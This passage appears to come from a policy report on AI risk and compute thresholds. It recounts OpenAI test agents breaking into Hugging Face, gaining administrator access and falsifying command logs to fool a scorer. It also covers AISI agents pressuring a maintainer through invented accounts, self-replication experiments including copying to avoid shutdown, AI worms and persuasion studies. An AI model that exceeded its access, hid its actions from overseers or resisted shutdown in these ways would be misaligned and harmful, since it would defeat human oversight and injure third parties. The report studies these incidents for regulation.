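Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own research network until 19 July, when a security alert prompted staff to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026)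 reports that the company made the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The METR and Redwood investigators had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. The number of participants is fairly reliable because it comes from message records, but the conclusions about motive depend more on Sol's analysis.

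### A failure that people could reverse

The agents depended on OpenAI's machines to run, so OpenAI could still stop all of them by ending its tests. It could also lock away the research model's weights, and Hugging Face could cancel credentials. OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying the model's weights to outside computers. It describes the theft of limited private data, which falls far short of a catastrophe as the state laws define it.

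But OpenAI's control over those machines was weakening. By 19 July agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Agents had also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the same technique could hide an attack from the staff who would need to stop it.

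Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last warning people get.

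### How much misconfigured tests explain

Sceptics can argue that these agents were following badly designed instructions in artificial conditions. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, let many of them run for days and left out the safeguards that it applies to its public products. When it repeated the test with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings are OpenAI's own, and it had improved the monitoring system with hindsight.

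The sceptics' argument is most convincing for three incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests, the models did have internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

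The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
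| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used the accounts of several people it had invented to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models took no unsanctioned action, but this is also weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Even if the runs had been independent, 44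 without an incident would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents went beyond the rules even in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell when, if ever, the Mythos 5 agent's behaviour reflected an understanding that its targets were real.

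Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The label fits all three cases, since the agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them and there is no sign that they wanted power or survival. But misconfiguration explains the Anthropic incidents much better than the Hugging Face one, where the agents identified the target in their reasoning as a real company outside the task. Ordinary users will also set impossible tasks and leave connections open by mistake, so to be safe in practice, a model must remain safe when they do.

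### Model size and self-replication

The two models in the Hugging Face attack were about the same size, according to OpenAI, but the research model accounted for nearly all of the agents involved. This may partly reflect how many copies of each model OpenAI ran. The company also points to differences in training. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced some of the cheating. The agents that drove the incident also used unusually large amounts of computation to reason about their tasks. A compute threshold would treat two such models alike, even though one had become much more likely to break rules.

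None of these incidents involved a model known to be small. AISI's summary does not give the sizes of the five models that stayed within the rules, so its results cannot show whether smaller models are safer. However, researchers have tested small models for self-replication, the ability to start a working copy of oneself. A model that could do this on computers its developer does not control would be much harder to stop than the agents at OpenAI.

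Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that two open-weight models had already done so. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer, and told it to "replicate yourself". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine. On the training-data figures in the paper, both models fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

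6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested 32 systems and reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 could copy themselves, including one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10 per cent of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. Only models that scored above a certain level on a general test of ability succeeded. But the researchers ran only ten trials per model, so the 10 per cent result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

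The tests were much easier than a real escape would be. In the 2024 study, the models worked in a folder that already contained their code and weights, and in the main trials they copied themselves on the same machine. They did not have to steal the weights, pay for a computer or hide from anyone. The paper also reports that a model avoided shutdown by copying itself, but the researchers had set up a program to give it that instruction when someone tried to switch it off. The task in the 2025 study was harder because the system had to gain access to a separate device, which the researchers simulated on their own server. The study also reports that in some cases a system copied itself without explicit instructions after finding signs that people planned to shut it down.

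AISI's tests, called RepliBench, cover more of the steps a model would need to take. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into obtaining money and other resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. They tested five frontier models on 86 tasks and found that the models posed no credible threat at that time but were improving rapidly. The models were good at obtaining computing power and poor at keeping access to it. In AISI's self-replication evaluations, models' success rates have risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, in controlled settings. AISI warns that a model that passed every separate task might still fail to carry out the whole sequence, so the 60 per cent figure is not the chance that a model would escape.

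In their review, Uuk and colleagues compared AISI's RepliBench with the 2025 Fudan study and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". They judged the Fudan results to be weakly plausible evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and the RepliBench results to be weak evidence that they can't. Neither study showed a model replicating for long while obtaining resources and avoiding detection. The results conflict less than they appear to, because a model might be able to install a copy of itself but not keep running without its developer's computers.

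A later experiment, reported in Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, also required an agent to break into a vulnerable machine and start a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, while the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 managed between 6 and 19 per cent. The larger model is sparse and uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, so total size is misleading here. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, but both were copying Qwen's weights rather than their own. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test machines to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results on a network with even moderate monitoring. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*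 add that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights would attract attention. This applies most to the largest models, since a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and less if compressed.

### A worm that needs no data centre

On 12 October Anthropic warned that small models might soon be able to spread between household devices by themselves, like a computer worm. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports that Anthropic thinks this could happen by the end of the year. No company could shut down such a worm centrally, because each infected device would help to run the model.

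The experiments did not produce such a worm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that they tested two parts of the idea separately. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters set up the software needed to run an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. In the other, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model across eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and across seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. None of the other open-weight models tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

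Cheap devices would also make a very slow worm. Fifteen television boxes, working together, ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens per second. A chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long would take:

10,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 25,600 seconds, or about seven hours

Outside experts mostly accept that small self-replicating models are coming, but they disagree about when and how dangerous they will be. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, says he would have expected serious cause for concern by the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech points out that the simulated devices were very easy to break into, and that criminals already run large networks of hijacked devices without AI. He expects AI to make such attacks cheaper, not to create a new kind. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*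 (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the research, and quotes an academic who thinks people using AI to hack are currently the greater threat. Critics also accuse Anthropic of encouraging fear to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals.

Large models now seem more likely than small ones to overcome a long series of obstacles, so the first serious failures will probably occur at companies that compute thresholds already cover. If small models later learn to spread by themselves, their size will make them more dangerous because they can run on more devices. By then, a law that places duties only on the developers of large models could do little about them.

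### Rules that begin at release

All of these incidents happened during testing. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only from public release would not have covered it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the draft bill as a way for the government to block a model's release. If the final text covered only release, a judge could not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, even though the draft includes a developer losing control of a model among the dangers that justify action.

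SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have covered internal tests, but only for models that exceeded the bill's thresholds. OpenAI says only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders cannot tell whether its training exceeded the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

SB 53's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use might come too late. OpenAI's agents left their first unsanctioned message on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, 60 days later, so the whole episode could fall between two summaries. The law might not require an incident report either. An intrusion that injures nobody counts as an incident only if the model deceived its developer, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents were trying to deceive a scorer instead. The FRONTIER Act's wider definition of an incident would remove that argument, and its emergency orders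 could stop internal use. But its 72-hour deadline would help little if a company took weeks to recognise what its staff had seen.

The EU's AI Act could treat the models in a case like this one differently. GPT-5.6 Sol is public, so the Act's duties for models with systemic risk could apply to it if OpenAI offers it in the EU. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, but it might fall under the Act's exclusion for research and development.

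A rule triggered by tested capability would also take effect too late to cover the tests themselves. Testers have to run a model to discover what it can do, often with its safeguards off, and these incidents happened during that kind of test. Strong isolation and live monitoring therefore have to be in place before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Developers can estimate training compute before testing starts, so it is a better trigger for these precautions than release or test results.

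Laws for developers may also fail to cover outside testers. AISI is a government body that does not develop the models it tests, and a partner's mistake contributed to the Anthropic incidents. AISI now plans to restrict internet access in its hacking tests and monitor them as they run, but it is doing so voluntarily. If OpenAI is right that open-weight models will soon have comparable abilities, anyone with enough computing power could run a similar experiment without a security team to notice when it went wrong.

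## Experiments on persuasion and model size

Researchers can test whether larger models are more persuasive by having models of different sizes try to change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford led three of the largest studies of AI persuasion, two of them with colleagues at AISI. Two compare large and small models, and the most recent compares frontier models with expert human persuaders.

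### Single messages from 24 models

For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, such as border restrictions and the electoral college. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the frontier models of spring 2024. The researchers gave the 22 open-weight models identical post-training to make the effect of size easier to see. They showed each of 25,982 American adults an AI-written message, a human-written message or no message, then measured their agreement with the policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

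A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points compared with no message. Persuasiveness rose with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, at 1.26 points per unit, so the gain from a tenfold increase in size was:

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters would therefore increase persuasiveness about as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. The gains for the largest models may be smaller than this, because a curve that flattens sooner fitted the data better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

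The two frontier models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. It was trained with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, under 2 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, cites Hackenburg's work as showing that models this small were more persuasive than a human control group. The single-message experiment does not support that claim, because no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

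Larger models may have been more persuasive mainly because they followed instructions better. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The frontier models already had perfect scores, so making them larger could not improve their persuasiveness in this way. But the researchers did not vary the score experimentally, so some other difference between large and small models could explain the pattern.

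*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the participants were disproportionately liberal, Democratic and female. Each small model also had only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for each frontier model, so the study could have missed a real difference of a few points between Qwen1.5-7B and the frontier models. Each participant read only one message of about 200 words, which gave the larger models little chance to answer objections.

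### Conversations and a small model brought level

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

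Other researchers have not always found this advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also made little difference in the British experiments, adding less than half a point.

The researchers measured several possible sources of persuasiveness separately:

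| Change | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using a reward model to choose the replies of two open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, compared with its older version | 3.5 |

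The researchers built the reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4o had used about 50 times more training compute than Llama.

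In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but fine-tuning the Llama models on 9,000 persuasive conversations had no clear effect. The improvement came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service. The small model therefore relied on a frontier model at every turn of the conversation, and OpenAI could have withdrawn that model. Someone working independently would need an open-weight reward model, and the experiments do not show how well one would perform. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at nearly 12 points, was also more persuasive than the version the small model matched.

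Persuasiveness depended heavily on how many checkable factual claims a model made. An AI model with web search rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, and its ratings of a subset agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Lying did not seem to explain its persuasiveness, since another model did not become more persuasive when told to invent information.

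### Debate champions and professional canvassers

The case for treating persuasion as a frontier risk became stronger in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. The full study covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political opinion, participants discussed one of ten British policies without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

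| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader in these experiments was reliably better than the AI.

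The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think, although giving away part of a small, unexpected bonus is an easy decision.

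### What a compute threshold would catch

The estimates from the British conversations make it possible to compare the two models in the report's earlier example. Llama 3.1 405B used about 14 times as much training compute as the 30-billion-parameter model. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, it should be more persuasive by:

1.6 × log₁₀(14) ≈ 1.8 points

Telling the smaller model to argue with facts would add 2.3 points on average, which could more than make up the difference unless the larger model's user gave it the same instruction. The EU's threshold falls between these two models, but it does not distinguish persuasive models from unpersuasive ones.

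A threshold of 10^26 operations would do worse. Hackenburg and colleagues used estimates that put GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 above it and GPT-4o at less than half of it. Yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either of the other two. The state laws that use this threshold do not list persuasion among their catastrophic risks, but if they did, GPT-4o would still fall below the threshold.

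The reward model would also count for almost nothing toward a compute threshold. It chose among Llama's replies without changing Llama's weights, so it added nothing to Llama's training compute.

The victory over human experts shows that frontier models are more persuasive than people, but it cannot justify the threshold on its own because the researchers tested no small models. The explanation they favour could also apply to small models, which can write long replies quickly too, though a small model may not be able to produce 37 relevant claims in one conversation. When the researchers held post-training constant, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The evidence that a small model can match a frontier one comes from models released in 2024, and both kinds have improved since. A fair test would give a current small model the same instructions and opponents as Claude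 Opus 4.6.

Until someone runs that test, compute is a weak but somewhat useful way to identify persuasive models. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the largest companies have the staff and data to gain an advantage through better post-training. This is an argument for basing rules on the company or the training method.

Restricting access to data from persuasive conversations may also be more useful than restricting access to computing power. AISI does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts from the 2026 study, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with changes in opinion to train a persuasive model. But a company with a popular chatbot could collect similar data from its own users.

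### From paid participants to voters

All three studies recruited and paid participants online. In the expert study, the political conversations with human or AI persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot, and those most willing to may be unusually interested in politics. The participants and persuaders were also strangers, and a voter might listen more closely to a friend.

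The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign might avoid much of this decline by approaching people shortly before a vote. In the earlier British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

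A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of people reached. If 5 per cent of voters had one such conversation, and it affected them as much as the paid participants, average opinion across the electorate would move by:

0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.6 points immediately

0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 points several months later

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a point on an opinion scale is not a percentage point of the vote. An opposing campaign could also use AI to push opinion back. Still, some elections are close enough for a small shift to matter, and a chatbot that people consult every week might have a larger effect than a single conversation, though the studies did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

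These doubts apply to large and small models alike, so they do not make compute a better trigger for regulation. They suggest that lawmakers should pay more attention to how many people a system reaches. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ far more in exposure than in persuasiveness. A moderately persuasive chatbot with 100 million users could therefore influence more people than a highly persuasive one with few users. The developer of such a popular chatbot could also affect public debate by deciding which positions it will argue for. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's number of users when designating models with systemic risk, and this criterion suits the danger better than the compute threshold does.

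A campaign or a foreign government can already hire skilled people to persuade, so the risk AI adds is mostly from lower cost and greater scale. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, and each could hold only one conversation at a time. An open-weight model could hold many at once without its developer knowing.

### OpenAI's decision and rules that ignore model size

The EU and OpenAI disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the main risks of frontier models. The EU's code of practice includes harmful manipulation among the risks in its safety and security chapter, but that chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 per cent of the compute at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the code would not require its developer to assess what someone might do with a reward model.

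OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it needs. The other categories were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*). It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

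OpenAI explained the new categories by setting out five criteria. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the model's ability to severe harm;
- measurable;
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- new, in that people could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI;
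- immediate or impossible to remedy.

Persuasion fits some of these criteria better than others. The experiments show that researchers can measure it, and AI may make it possible to hold persuasive conversations at a new scale and cost. But a shift in opinion is hard to connect to thousands of deaths, and even a stolen election might not count as severe harm under this definition. Opinions can also shift back, as they mostly did in the follow-up survey. OpenAI's decision is therefore consistent with its criteria, but they leave out damage to democracy unless it also kills people or costs a great deal of money.

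thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, which the company uses for possible severe risks that do not yet meet all five criteria. He had considered its inclusion a strength of the original framework, because other laboratories' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators, or as a matter for its usage rules.

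OpenAI made the change three months before the preprint on persuasive conversations appeared and more than a year before the study of human experts. It has since had an opportunity to reconsider, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* in August that the company was revising the framework, though because of hacking, not persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the April 2025 update.

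Unlike a compute threshold, the company's limits on political campaigning can apply to every model it hosts, regardless of size. They don't restrict people who use another developer's open-weight model.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques covers such a person, at least formally. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and does not depend on how much compute was used to train the model.

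But the ban would probably not cover most of the persuasion in these experiments. A chatbot that gives a voter 37 mostly accurate claims in favour of a policy is making a lawful argument. Even if a third of the claims were false, a regulator would still have to show that the system was using a deceptive technique, that it distorted the voter's decision and that significant harm was likely. The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, again regardless of size, but companies do not have to follow the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

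China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, depend on the kind of service a company offers rather than the size of its model. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents ahead of the rules. It makes sense to look for persuasion in such services, because people may return to the same artificial companion every day and come to trust it. Rules for service providers are much harder to apply to someone who runs a small model privately and uses it to contact strangers, because no company hosts the conversation.

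## Claude Mythos Preview and the spread of hacking ability to open models

For hacking, unlike persuasion, several groups have measured how far recent open-weight models trail frontier models. Interest in this question grew after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, and withheld it from commercial release. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected such a model to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

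### Why Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability, so it gave trusted defenders early access through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

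This total does not show how many of the flaws have been fixed. After a defender finds a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it and write a patch, and then every user has to install it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an independent test of the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

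In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could be chance, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

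Both simulations were easier than attacking a well-run company. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but not how well it would do against better-defended ones.

### Astra and a hardened network

In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The company released the model but restricted its strongest hacking functions. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

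A harder test followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both Astra models took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI spent five months building the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

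Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also lists reasons for caution: the network had automated protection but no security staff, one important Windows defence was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

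AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve them. A live security team could make them worse. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

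### Measurements of the lag

Capability lag is the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and an open-weight or smaller model matching it. Testers estimate it by finding an older closed model that scored about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method in July 2026 for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

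The lag ranges from 4 to 7 months partly because it was measured with two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks that each required a particular hacking skill. On the simulated network attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months.

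The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

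Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the length of tasks by the time human experts need to complete them. By this measure, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that the best models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

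| Source | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open-weight models generally | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
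| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI warned in July that its estimate, which was based on past releases, could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The first partial evidence came that month from tests of Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

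### How followers catch up

Distillation can shorten the lag, but a distilled model may learn some abilities less well than others. In the joint tests, Kimi K3 never built an exploit that gave an attacker full control over a target program, while the most capable models did so for 20 of 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap. If a closed model refuses to write exploits, its outputs will contain few examples of the hardest steps for another model to learn from.

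A developer can fill that gap with its own post-training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, reported by Kumari, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), which is too close to show a clear difference. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in tighter rules for open-weight models, but it says its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

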